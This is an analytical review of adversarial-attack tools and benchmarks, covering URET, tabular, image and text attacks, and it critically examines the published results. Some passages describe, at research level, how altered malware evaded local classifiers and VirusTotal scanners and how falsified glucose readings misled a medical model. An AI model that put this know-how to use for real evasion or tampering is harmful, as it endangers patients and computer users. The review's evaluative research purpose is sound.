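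Eykholt and colleagues chose those 13 features because a real domain name could probably reproduce changes to them, but they don't report finding any such names. Compared with the feature-target test, success rose for brute force and annealing but fell from 50% to 42% for the lookup table and from 27% to 6% for random ranking, although they describe an overall rise.

### Executable files

The third study used 93 malicious programs that a classifier trained on the EMBER data had correctly flagged. HopSkipJump produced a misclassified feature vector for each program. URET's trained ranker then chose up to three changes to the program's header or packaging to bring its features closer to that vector. The classifier classified 38 of the altered programs as harmless, an attack success rate of 41% with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

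Eykholt and colleagues don't explain how they picked these 93 files from a test set of 200,000. They report only one search, without a baseline of random changes, so nobody can tell how much the ranker contributed. The paper doesn't mention running the altered files to check that they still worked.

Eykholt and colleagues then submitted the 38 successful files to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with more than 60 antivirus products. The average detection rate fell from 82% for the original files to 58% for the altered ones. They see this as a sign that files which fool one model will often fool others.

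The drop is large, but its cause is unclear. The changes that fooled the local classifier may also have fooled the antivirus products. But many of these products compare files with stored signatures of known malware, and almost any change to a file might break such a match. The researchers could have tested this by uploading the 55 altered files that failed to fool the local classifier, or files with random changes. If detection of those files fell just as far, evading the local classifier would not explain the drop. The paper gives no results for either group.

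The lowest detection rate in the VirusTotal results fell from 50% to 6%. The 6% probably describes one altered file, which about four of the 60 or so scanners flagged. Eykholt and colleagues read it as one scanner that caught only 6% of the altered files, but their separate figures for six anonymous scanners don't fit that reading. If the rates were per scanner, every scanner would have caught between 50% and 90% of the original malware, but one of the six caught 43% and three caught all of it.

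Those six scanners all caught a smaller share of the malware after the changes, with drops of 2 to 44 percentage points. Four of them also flagged harmless files, so their precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious) fell from 100% to between 60% and 77%. The paper doesn't describe the harmless files, but if they had gone through the same changes, some scanners may have treated the changes themselves as suspicious. A real attacker would then gain less from the changes than the average suggests.

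### Training a classifier on the attacks

Eykholt and colleagues also compared ordinary training of the domain-name classifier with two kinds of adversarial training. One used feature vectors generated by projected gradient descent, and the other used real domain names altered with URET.

| Training | Accuracy on unmodified names | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92% | 19% |
| On altered feature vectors | 82% | 29% |
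| On altered domain names | 92% | 45% |

Training on altered domain names raised accuracy under attack by 26 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Training on altered feature vectors raised accuracy under attack by only ten points and lowered ordinary accuracy by ten. One likely reason is that many of the altered vectors correspond to no possible domain name, so the model adapts to inputs it will never receive and becomes less accurate on real ones. However, Eykholt and colleagues report only one set of results for projected gradient descent, and smaller changes to the vectors might have reduced ordinary accuracy less.

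URET generated both the third model's training examples and the attacks that tested all three models. This gave the third model an advantage because, unlike the second, it had been trained on the kinds of edit used in the attacks. The 45% figure shows that training on a set of permitted edits helps against those edits. That is useful to a defender who knows which edits attackers can make, but attacks that use other edits might still work as well as before.

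The paper also doesn't specify which search produced the test attacks or whether URET attacked each newly trained model afresh, and either detail could change the result. If the test reused names that had fooled the original classifier, it would have missed new weaknesses in the retrained models. Even by the reported figures, the best model misclassified more than half of the attacked names.

### Gaps in the evidence

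Outsiders can repeat only part of this work. Eykholt and colleagues released the mortgage data, the five mortgage models and most of the search code, but not the trained ranker. This is enough to repeat 20 of the 25 mortgage results in the table above. They withheld the data and model code for domain names as proprietary, and the malware samples as both proprietary and risky. Reviewers who ran the released examples could confirm that URET can attack mortgage models, but they could not check the domain name and malware results, which are part of the evidence that URET works on a variety of inputs.

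The case studies also don't include images, although Eykholt and colleagues present URET as suitable for any type of data. All the models are binary classifiers, so the results don't show how well the search works with more than two classes.

The results include no tailored attack, which is their largest gap. Eykholt and colleagues concede that URET "may not be the most efficient" compared with work designed for one domain, and that Counterfit and TextAttack may be faster or more successful on text. These concessions are reasonable, but without measurements a tester can't tell whether the loss is two percentage points or fifty.

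The malware study could easily have measured how much URET's search gains or loses compared with a tailored attack. URET's file changes came from Gym-Malware, a tailored attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose among them. The study could have run both tools on the same 93 files, with the same changes and the same number of queries.

### Use by another research group

Researchers at the University of British Columbia and the National Research Council Canada have since used URET on medical data. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) attacked a model that predicts blood glucose in people with diabetes. A false prediction of high glucose could lead the system to recommend a dangerous amount of insulin. In this scenario, the attacker intercepts the Bluetooth signal from a glucose monitor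 and changes the readings.

*Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack used URET and gives its success rates for six patients. For fasting readings, URET made the model mistake normal glucose for high glucose in 67.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the patient. For readings after meals, the range was 44.2% to 97.9%.

The researchers required every altered reading to lie between 125 and 499 milligrams per decilitre when fasting, or between 180 and 499 after a meal. The upper limit was the highest value in the data, and the lower limits are the points at which doctors consider glucose high. URET could therefore only replace a normal reading with a high one, and a model that relies on recent readings would often predict high glucose after that, whatever high value URET chose. Comparing URET with an attack that always submits 499 would show how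 much the search adds. The limits also apply to each reading separately, so they don't rule out an implausible jump between readings taken five minutes apart.

In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) applied URET to models that predict death and sepsis in hospital patients. They used brute force with a beam width of 5 and a depth of 2, the same settings as in IBM's mortgage test. This is some evidence that outsiders can apply URET to new tasks without much adjustment, although each attack changed only one vital sign within a fixed range, which is a simple task for a general framework.

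The attack took about 1,526 seconds per patient on the glucose model, compared with 2.4 on the mortality model and 0.9 on the sepsis model. Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the difference to the glucose model forecasting several steps ahead, while the other two forecast only one. The amount of data probably matters too, since the glucose data has around 12,500 readings per patient and the sepsis data has one per hour of a hospital stay. If URET attacked every glucose reading, it spent only about 0.12 seconds on each.

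*ROAST* also includes the kind of check that IBM's adversarial training experiment lacked. Its detectors screen medical readings for signs of tampering and are trained on data from the patients whose readings an attack changes least. To see whether the benefit depended on the attack used to pick those patients, the researchers picked them with one attack and tested the detectors with another, using URET and three gradient attacks. The detectors caught an average of 73% of the altered readings when the two attacks were the same and 71% when they differed. Against projected gradient descent, however, they caught only 62%, compared with 65% for detectors trained on altered data from all patients. None of the four attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so an adaptive attack could lower these figures further.

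## Comparisons on tables and executable files

Eykholt and colleagues didn't compare URET with a tailored attack, but other researchers have run general and tailored attacks on the same model. Most used tables, because a computer can quickly check whether an altered row obeys the rules.

### Standard attacks on an intrusion detector

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that runs five attacks on a model for tabular data and turns the results into a single score. Four of the attacks come from image research: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, ZOO (which estimates gradients from confidence scores) and Carlini & Wagner (which needs the gradients themselves). The fifth, A2PM, is tailored to tables. The tester specifies which combinations of categories it may use and how much it may change each number.

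In one comparison, researchers tested a CatBoost model, which consists of decision trees, on 1,000 records of network traffic. The model sorts traffic into harmless connections and three kinds of intrusion, with an accuracy of 99.7%. It uses only four features: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The Carlini & Wagner attack couldn't run because it needs gradients, which the model doesn't have.

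Each image attack ran once as designed and once with a final correction that rounded whole-number columns and kept only one value for each category. The table gives the share of the 737 intrusions that the model then classified as harmless, and the total time for the corrected version.

| Attack | As designed | Corrected afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 100% | 12% | 385 s |
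| HopSkipJump | 100% | 48% | 163 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 4.5 s |
| A2PM | 85% | not needed | 0.16 s |

The two scores of 100% are meaningless because HopSkipJump put values as high as 247,739 in the connection-state columns, which should hold only 0 or 1. It probably treated those columns as if they were on the same scale as the byte count. Some of this is a fault in the set-up, since the image attacks ran on default settings. If a tester had rescaled the columns first, the correction might have removed fewer successes.

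ZOO made no changes at all, probably because small changes to a record rarely alter the scores of a tree-based model.

A2PM was about 1,000 times faster than HopSkipJump and fooled the model far more often than the corrected version. Its successful attacks typically changed only one category, while HopSkipJump's changed both. But A2PM had more information from the tester, and Silva and colleagues don't report how many queries each attack made. Because there were only two categorical columns, they could also have tried every combination of protocol and state to see how much each search missed.

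### Whether the AURORA score is sound

AURORA discounts successes that lie too far from the original records. The limit is

threshold = 2C + Σ |median of column j|

where C is the number of categorical columns and the sum covers the numerical ones. Changing a category switches one entry off and another on, which counts as a distance of 2. Here the two categories contribute 4 and the scaled medians only about 0.03. AURORA also adds a penalty to the distance for invalid categories.

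If the distance D is within the threshold, the success rate counts in full. Otherwise, let x = D − threshold. AURORA multiplies the rate by

- 1 − 0.9x / threshold, if x is at most the threshold
- threshold / (20 × (x − threshold / 2)), if x is larger.

Without a target class, the uncorrected HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's predictions, at a distance of 147.22. This exceeds the threshold of 4.03 by 143.19 (x), which gives a multiplier of 0.0014 and an adjusted rate of 0.12%.

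The robustness score is 100 minus the average of three percentages: the adjusted success rate of targeted attacks, the adjusted share of changed predictions, and the relative loss of accuracy. The worst-case version takes the highest value of each percentage across all attacks. The middle row below applies this formula to the published figures without A2PM.

| Attacks included | Worst-case score |
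|---|---|
| A2PM and the corrected image attacks | 13 |
| The corrected image attacks alone | 55.5 |
| The image attacks as designed | 73 |

A score of 73 counts as "robust" on AURORA's scale, but it results from an inconsistent discount, which reduces two of the percentages to almost nothing and leaves the loss of accuracy at 81%. The score would be nearly 100 if the discount applied to all three percentages, and 12 if it applied to none. Impossible records are no evidence of robustness, so this set of attacks was not a valid test of the model. Silva and colleagues say the 73 shows how a user could misjudge a model and is not an assessment of it.

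The method has other problems. It applies one multiplier, based on a median distance, to the whole success rate, so a few valid successes among many absurd ones would add almost nothing to the score. It doesn't check whether values in different columns are compatible, so a record that combines UDP with a connection reset, which is a TCP event, would count as valid. One adjusted rate is 10.2%, up from an unadjusted 9.4%, although the formula can't raise a rate. The standard version of the score averages over all attacks, so including one that never works, such as ZOO, makes the model look safer.

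The difference between 13 and 55.5 is more useful. A tester with only the corrected image attacks would have called this detector "moderately robust", but the tailored attack got 85% of the intrusions past it.

Itzhakev and colleagues propose a different plausibility check, which tests whether an altered record is anomalous compared with records of the class the model now predicts for it. For example, an intrusion that the model classifies as harmless should resemble harmless traffic. The check could catch an unusual combination of protocol and state that a distance measure would miss.

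### Attacks that follow a table's rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares the rules that published attacks on tables can follow. LowProFool handles only continuous numbers, and three other attacks handle only categories. Four more handle both but can't enforce rules that link columns. Itzhakev and colleagues credit one of these four with preserving correlations between columns, but a correlation is looser than an exact rule like "the total must equal savings plus spending".

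The exceptions were two attacks from Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*. One, CPGD, adds the rules to projected gradient descent. The other, MOEVA, is a genetic search. The 2024 attack, called CAA, improves the first and combines it with the second:

1. The gradient attack, now called CAPGD, tries to raise the model's loss minus a penalty for broken rules. In the earlier example of a financial record, savings of 45, spending of 65 and a total of 95 would carry a penalty of 15. After each step, CAPGD recalculates any column that a formula determines, so the total becomes 110. It halves its step size when progress slows, and it starts once from the original row and once from a random row nearby.
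2. If that fails, MOEVA takes over. It starts with copies of the original row, which is valid, then combines and randomly alters them. It favours rows that do well on three measures: how close the model is to the wrong answer, how far the row is from the original, and how badly it breaks the rules.

CAPGD takes ten steps. MOEVA needs only the model's scores and runs for 100 rounds, generating 100 new rows in each, for a total of 10,000 candidates per input.

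Simonetto and colleagues tested the attacks on five kinds of neural network and four datasets, using the same L2 limit for all of them. They attacked only correctly classified rows from one class, such as phishing links or rejected loans, and counted invalid results as failed attacks. The table shows the share of rows in that class that the models still classified correctly, averaged over the five networks. Its last row shows the running time averaged over all 20 models.

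| Data | Rules linking columns | No attack | LowProFool | BF* | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing links | 14 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Loans | about 10 | 68% | 68% | 51% | 18% | 18% | 13% |
| Botnet traffic | 360 | 96% | 96% | 79% | 96% | 65% | 65% |
| Intensive care patients | about 30 | 77% | 77% | 73% | 47% | 54% | 45% |
| Average time | | | not given | 1,069 s | 4 s | 85 s | 63 s |

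LowProFool, which ignores the rules, found valid misclassified rows for only three inputs in the whole experiment. CAPGD found them for more than 6,700.

BF* is the most similar to URET of the attacks compared here, because it searches a graph of permitted changes and builds on the work of Kulynych and colleagues. It was the best attack on only one of the 20 models, where it beat CAA by 0.6 percentage points, and it was by far the slowest. But unlike URET, it can't enforce links between columns, and it was limited to 100 iterations, so these results are only a rough guide to how URET would perform.

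CAA, which combines CAPGD and MOEVA, succeeded on more inputs than either attack alone. CAPGD succeeded on 477 inputs that MOEVA and BF* both missed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 that CAPGD and BF* both missed. CAA runs the faster CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the remaining inputs, which saved time on most models. On the botnet data, where CAPGD never succeeded, CAA took slightly longer than MOEVA alone.

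Even this attack can make a weak model look strong if its search is too short. One botnet detector still classified 94% of the rows correctly after the standard 100 rounds, but its accuracy fell below 40% with 200 rounds and to zero with 1,000. Two of the other botnet detectors resisted the attack at every setting, so a tester would need the longer search to tell robust detectors from weak ones.

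A looser limit on changes does not always help the attack either. On one of the loan models, raising the L2 limit from 1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 2.2% to 7.1%. Every row permitted under the smaller limit was still permitted, so accuracy rose because the search became worse at finding rows that the model misclassifies.

### Ranking models with an attack that ignores the rules

An organisation with many models may care more about which one is most robust than about exact success rates. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets, and compared the results with those of attacks that ignored the rules. They found no relation between the two sets of results for models with ordinary training. A bank choosing the most robust of several loan models with an attack that ignores the rules might therefore do no better than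 chance.

When the models were adversarially trained with extra synthetic data, the two measures were correlated for three of the five kinds of network. A tester would have to know that a model belonged to one of these groups before relying on the attack that needs less computation.

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that ignoring the rules for valid data makes models look too robust, while Silva and colleagues warn that it makes them look too vulnerable. The difference comes from how invalid results are scored. Simonetto and colleagues' benchmark replaces an invalid row with the original and counts the attack as failed, so a model gets a perfect result against an attack that produces nothing valid. Silva and colleagues object to evaluations that count an invalid row as a successful attack. Reporting the share of valid results alongside the success rate avoids both errors.

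Measuring robustness on only one class can also mislead. One phishing detector in the benchmark still classified 91.8% of phishing links correctly under attack, but its accuracy on all links was only 70%, and its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 59% of ordinary links. A model that flags most links is hard to evade, but it raises too many false alarms to be useful.

### Feature vectors and real files

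The benchmark includes a table of 24,222 features computed from Windows programs. CAA hardly affected the five networks trained on it, but Simonetto and colleagues go too far in calling them "completely robust". The search ran for 100 rounds over thousands of columns and may have failed because it was too short, as it did on the botnet detector. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues had used MOEVA on features from a similar collection of programs and found valid misclassified vectors for 39% of the malware, although that model was a random forest, so the result doesn't show that the networks are weak.

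Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, compare attacks on feature vectors with AIMED, an attack on real programs. AIMED uses a genetic search to choose ten changes to a malicious file. It gives the modified file to the classifier only after running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, to check that it still works. The table compares the attacks they used on malware. PGD stands for projected gradient descent.

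| Attack | What it changes | Share that obeys the listed rules | Time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Feature vector | 0% | 0.002 s |
| MOEVA without rules | Feature vector | 2% | not given |
| MOEVA | Feature vector | 100% | 36 s |
| AIMED | File | 100% | 45 s |

AIMED got about 24% of the malware past a random forest, less than MOEVA's 39% in the earlier study, but AIMED's successes are working programs. MOEVA's 100% in the table means only that its vectors obeyed a list of rules, such as that the number of individual imports can't exceed the total. There is no general way to turn such a vector back into a file.

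The rule check is also weaker evidence for AIMED than it looks, because Dyrmishi and colleagues derived some of the rules from files AIMED produced. The evidence that AIMED's files work comes mainly from running them in the sandbox.

Working on vectors saves a lot of time only if the attack ignores the rules. For 1,500 examples, the table implies 3 seconds for PGD, 15 hours for MOEVA and 19 hours for AIMED. Elsewhere, the same paper reports one to two minutes per file for AIMED, which would mean 25 to 50 hours. At 19 hours for AIMED, a team that chose MOEVA instead would save about a fifth of the time but would not produce any files. It would avoid building file edits and a sandbox, although someone who knows the format would still have to write the rules.

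Attacks on real files also differ in how they choose the next change. Earlier attacks used methods such as deep Q-learning, which takes into account the changes already made. *MAB-Malware* (2020) argues for ignoring earlier changes, because the search then has much less to learn. It treats each combination of a change and the content it uses as a separate slot machine with an unknown payout, and learns which combinations work best. URET's lookup table similarly keeps one average score for each transformation.

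The paper also warns about needless changes. If a file evades detection after five changes but only one of them mattered, crediting all five steers the search toward changes that didn't help. Both ideas are plausible, but comparing MOEVA with AIMED can't test them, because MOEVA alters numbers and AIMED alters programs.

### Training on inputs that cannot exist

An unrealistic attack could still be useful if training a model on its results protected the model from realistic attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this on network traffic, text and malware. They trained one version of each model on the unrealistic attack, which takes less compute, and another on the realistic attack, then attacked all versions with the realistic one.

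The realistic attack on traffic was FENCE, which keeps the traffic statistics consistent. The realistic attack on text was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The unrealistic attack on text swapped single characters. The table gives the accuracy under the realistic attack.

| Data | Ordinary training | Trained on the unrealistic attack | Trained on the realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
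| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 9% | 18% |
| Offensive tweets | 12% | 19% | 43% |
| News articles | 16% | 17% | 26% |
| Malware | 76% | 77% | 95% |

For botnet traffic, training on unrealistic records from PGD worked as well as training on realistic ones from FENCE. PGD was also about eight times faster and reduced ordinary performance less. For text, training on unrealistic examples gave only part of the protection that realistic ones did, and for malware it gave almost none. Using four times as many unrealistic examples did not improve the results for text or malware.

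Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the changes the attacks make to an input. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. On the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, so a model that learns to rely less on that feature is protected from both.

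The malware result is harder to interpret because the vector attacks differed from AIMED in realism and made much smaller changes. The PGD examples also came from a neural network, while the model being trained was a random forest. Larger changes, or examples made for the forest itself, might have given more protection.

The published figures for how far each attack moved the malware probably also contain an error. The measure is the distance moved divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified harmless file. Its average is 42 for AIMED, with a reported standard deviation of 0, and 0.02 for MOEVA, with a reported standard deviation of 629. Distances can't be negative, so an average of 0.02 over some 1,500 files rules out a spread that large, and the two standard deviations were probably swapped. If so, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average.

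The experiment still supports a low-effort first step, in which a team can train on a small number of unrealistic examples and test the model against a few realistic ones. If that doesn't help, the results for text and malware suggest that generating more unrealistic examples won't either. This is consistent with IBM's small test on domain names, where training on real names worked better than training on altered vectors.

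### How much comes from constraints and how much from search

The 2021 study by Simonetto and colleagues lets readers separate the two because it reports misclassification with and without the rules. "Papernot" is the study's name for an older attack run on the random forests.

| Model and data | Attack | Misclassified, rules ignored | Misclassified and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, botnet traffic | PGD | 100% | 0% |
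| | MOEVA | 100% | 100% |
| Neural network, loans | PGD | 22% | 0% |
| | CPGD | 22% | 10% |
| | MOEVA | 99.9% | 97% |
| Random forest, phishing links | Papernot | 11% | 9% |
| | MOEVA | 32% | 32% |
| Random forest, malware features | Papernot | 52% | 0% |
| | MOEVA | 100% | 39% |

On botnet traffic, the whole gap between PGD and MOEVA comes from constraints. PGD fooled the network every time, but never with a valid record. On loan applications, PGD would have succeeded only 22% of the time even if all its results had been valid, so better search must account for at least 75 of the 97 percentage points in MOEVA's lead. The phishing results also suggest that the gap comes mainly from search.

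The rules don't explain PGD's poor result on loans, because ignoring them makes the task easier. Later improvements to the gradient attack support this. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the adaptive step size from CAPGD, average accuracy under attack rose from 34% to 48% on phishing links and from 47% to 63% on patients. Removing the recalculation of dependent columns made no difference on either dataset. The recalculation mattered more on loans, whose rules include non-linear formulas such as the one for monthly instalments. Removing it raised accuracy from 18% to 30%, while removing the adaptive steps raised it to 23%.

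It also matters when an attack applies the rules. The 2021 study ran PGD first and then used a mathematical solver to find a valid record nearby. On botnet traffic, the solver repaired every record, but none of the repaired records fooled the model. The correction in AURORA preserved nearly half of HopSkipJump's successes, but it only had to round numbers and pick a category, not satisfy 360 rules at once. A general framework for tables therefore needs to enforce the rules while it searches, as URET can, and even then its search needs tuning.

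For executable files, the gap cannot be divided in the same way from these studies, because the attacks could not make the same changes. MOEVA altered almost only the byte-frequency features, while AIMED also altered many imported-function features. A longer search over the feature vector might have reached some of these, but it would still not have produced a program. Most of the gap for executables therefore probably comes from the transformations, which someone who knows the file format has to write.

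## Comparisons on images and text

Validity is rarely a problem for images, so comparisons on them mostly measure how well an attack searches and how much the attacker can observe. Validity is harder to judge for text, because nobody can write an exact rule for whether a changed sentence keeps its meaning. The measured success of an attack on text therefore depends heavily on which changes the tester accepts.

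### Labels, scores and substitute models

Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, compared 59 black-box attacks on image classifiers. The attacks fall into three groups:

- Label-only attacks begin with an image that the model gets wrong and move it towards the original, as HopSkipJump does.
- Score-based attacks begin at or near the original and change it within a fixed limit until another class overtakes the right one.
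- Transfer attacks never query the target. They use the gradients of a substitute model and submit the result.

In the main tests on ImageNet, untargeted query-based attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks could make up to 100,000, because most of them failed on every image when limited to 10,000.

The best label-only attack, CISA, and the best score-based attack, MCG, both use a substitute model to find promising directions and queries to correct them. In Suya, Suri and colleagues' *SoK* (2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images with 10,000 queries, while attacks given the score for every class succeeded on nearly all of them with the same number.

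Transfer attacks did surprisingly well for attacks that make no queries. The best combination that Zheng and colleagues tried fooled the target models 78.5% of the time on average, counting any wrong answer as a success. That average is inflated because all five of the combination's substitute models were also among the 17 targets. If the attack fooled those five every time, its average on the other twelve was about 70%.

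These rankings are most useful for estimating what an outsider could do, because an organisation doesn't need a substitute for its own model. They may not apply to other types of input, since Suya and colleagues point out that good pretrained models are easy to find for images but may not exist in other domains, especially security-critical ones.

The size of images is another reason for caution. When Zheng and colleagues shrank the ImageNet pictures but kept the same limit on changes to each colour value, the attacks succeeded less often. A linear model shows one way this can happen. If each of n values can change by ε, and each has a weight of size w, the score can move by n × w × ε. Tiny changes to 150,000 values can therefore add up to a large change in the score, while changes of the same size to the 20 columns of a loan application add up to much less.

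### Square Attack and the structure of pictures

Square Attack is a score-based attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues introduced in 2020. It makes no attempt to estimate a gradient. In the version for the L∞ norm, with a limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with thin vertical stripes, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each of the three colours, raise or lower the whole square by the full ε from the original.
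3. Query the model and calculate the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. Keep the new square if the margin falls, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with squares that get smaller as the search goes on, and stop when the margin drops below zero.

Square Attack uses the fact that neighbouring pixels are related. Image networks often process small patches, so a uniform change to a patch can affect them more than the same amount of scattered noise. Changing a whole square uniformly also makes the search much smaller. A square of 20 by 20 pixels contains 1,200 colour values. If the attack chose up or down separately for each value, there would be 2¹²⁰⁰ possibilities. Square Attack makes one choice for each of the three colours, so there are only eight.

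Neighbouring columns in a mortgage application have no such connection, so the same trick would be no help there.

Zheng and colleagues found Square Attack the best of the score-based attacks that rely on random search. Its success rate rose from 31% to 100% as the limit on changes to each colour value rose from 1/255 to 32/255 of the value's range. NES, which estimates gradients from random noise and makes no use of neighbouring pixels, reached only 79% at the largest limit. The whole difference can't be attributed to changing pixels in squares, because the two attacks also search in different ways. A fair test would run the same random search once with squares and once with the same number of scattered pixels.

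At the smallest limit, MCG and Square Attack both succeeded on 31% of images, so the paper's figures don't quite support its claim that attacks with substitute models are better at every limit. Any advantage MCG had there must have been in the number of queries.

ART includes Square Attack, which is another example of a tailored attack inside a general framework.

### Unequal information and unequal time

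A comparison of two attacks is hard to interpret when one has more information than the other. Suya and colleagues give the example of ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four substitute models. In its developers' comparison, ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as Square Attack, which used no substitute models. Suya and colleagues then gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They attacked the substitutes, submitted the resulting images to the target, and ran Square Attack only where those images did not fool the target.

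| Attack | Uses the substitute models | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal information, the older attack needed less than a tenth of the queries. But very few images probably needed close to its average of 117. If the leftover images needed 2,317 queries each and the rest needed one, only about 5% were left over. Most of the saving would then come from how closely the substitutes resembled the target, and a tester whose model isn't similar to any public one should expect to need many more queries.

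Attacks that use more of a model's output can also do worse than attacks that use less. Many commercial services return scores only for the most likely classes, but Suya and colleagues found just one published attack designed for that case. They adapted Square Attack to use only the top class's score. Their version beat the published attack but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label. Testers should therefore also try attacks that need less information than the model provides.

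Comparing attacks by iterations instead of time can reverse their ranking. When Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks for 100 iterations each, SMI-FGSM did slightly better than MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% once it had enough iterations, so stopping at the customary 40 would have badly understated its performance.

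More iterations don't always help. Against an adversarially trained model, the success rate of another transfer attack peaked after about ten iterations and then fell, even though the loss on the substitute kept improving for the attacker. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar decline in several attacks that build up momentum from earlier steps. An outsider has no reliable way to tell when to stop, because attacks succeed on the substitute almost at once. An organisation with its own model can check the target after every iteration.

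Easy tests don't show these differences, because almost every attack succeeds close to 100% of the time on ordinary models when the limit is generous and any wrong answer counts. Suya and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks on targeted goals, smaller limits and adversarially trained models.

The ranking of attacks may also depend on the measure used. According to their survey, attacks that estimate gradients tend to be better at finding the smallest change that fools a neural network, while attacks without gradient estimates tend to do better within a fixed limit on the size of the change, especially under L∞.

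### One attack in several libraries

Even two runs of nominally the same attack can differ greatly. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on images. The code came from six libraries, including ART, and from the attacks' original developers. Almost all implementations kept their default settings, and each had 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

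To score an attack, they plot the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change. A stronger attack makes accuracy fall sooner, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. They also construct an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest successful change that any tested attack found. The score, called optimality, is

optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

where A is the area for the attack, A* the area for the ideal attack, and R the area if no attack ever worked. Suppose R is 0.9 and A* is 0.3. An attack with an area of 0.45 then has an optimality of 0.45 / 0.6, or 75%. A score of 100% would mean that no other tested attack found a smaller change for any image, though an untested one still might.

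The largest differences they describe involve APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.

| Data and norm | Stronger implementation | Weaker implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L1 | Original code, 90.9% | ART, 25.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | Original code, 97.5% | ART, 77.5% |
| ImageNet, L2 | AdvLib, 95.9% | Original code, 36.2% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | AdvLib, 97% | Original code, 39.1% |

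The first of these gaps barely shows in the ordinary success rate. With no limit on the size of the change, ART's version fooled the model on 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images under the L1 norm and the original code fooled it on 100%, but ART's version needed much larger changes.

Cinà and colleagues trace ART's low score to one default setting. ART starts APGD from five random points, while the original code starts from one. APGD works within a fixed limit, so the benchmark runs it repeatedly with different limits to find the smallest one at which the attack succeeds. If one start takes 200 passes and the benchmark allows 2,000, the original code can try ten limits, but ART's version can try only two. The gap is partly due to the benchmark searching over limits with a restricted number of passes. A tester who cares about a single limit and has plenty of computing time would be less affected by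 ART's default, and might even benefit from the extra starts.

Some of the gap in the first row may also come from comparing two different algorithms. The paper's tables label the stronger attack APGD-ℓ1, a version designed for the ℓ1 norm, and ART's attack simply APGD. The second row is therefore the safer guide to how much ART's defaults weaken an attack.

On ImageNet, the original code was the weaker version. Cinà and colleagues note that it used cross-entropy as its loss, whereas AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are a model's raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities. The loss is

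DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the logit of the right class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 30, 10 and 5, and the first class is right, DLR is −20/25 = −0.8. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves it at −0.8. Cross-entropy behaves differently. The same multiplication pushes the probability of the right class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the loss to zero, and the gradient disappears. A model can therefore resist an attack based on cross-entropy merely because its scores are large.

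The tests also found bugs. One library's version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and one version of FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest change, crashed while pulling the image back within its limits. Many implementations return the last image they tried even if an earlier one was better. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to audit an implementation before relying on it. A team that uses ART can run the original code or AdvLib on a small sample and compare the size of the changes it finds with ART's.

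These losses have little to do with how many kinds of input a framework accepts. AdvLib also collects many attacks, yet some of its versions beat the original code. A large collection is risky because few users will check every default in it.

### The four parts of a text attack

TextAttack, the library that Counterfit relies on for text, builds each attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the attack has succeeded, for instance because the label has changed, and scores how close a failed attempt came.
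- The constraints decide which changed texts are acceptable. They may limit the number of altered words or require a minimum similarity in meaning.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with one of its 20 nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings.
- The search method decides which of the proposed changes to try, and in what order.

URET divides an attack in much the same way. The constraints are the hardest part for text. Words that appear in similar contexts often have similar embeddings, so "good" and "bad" may be close neighbours. Swapping one for the other in a film review will probably change the model's answer, but the correct answer changes too.

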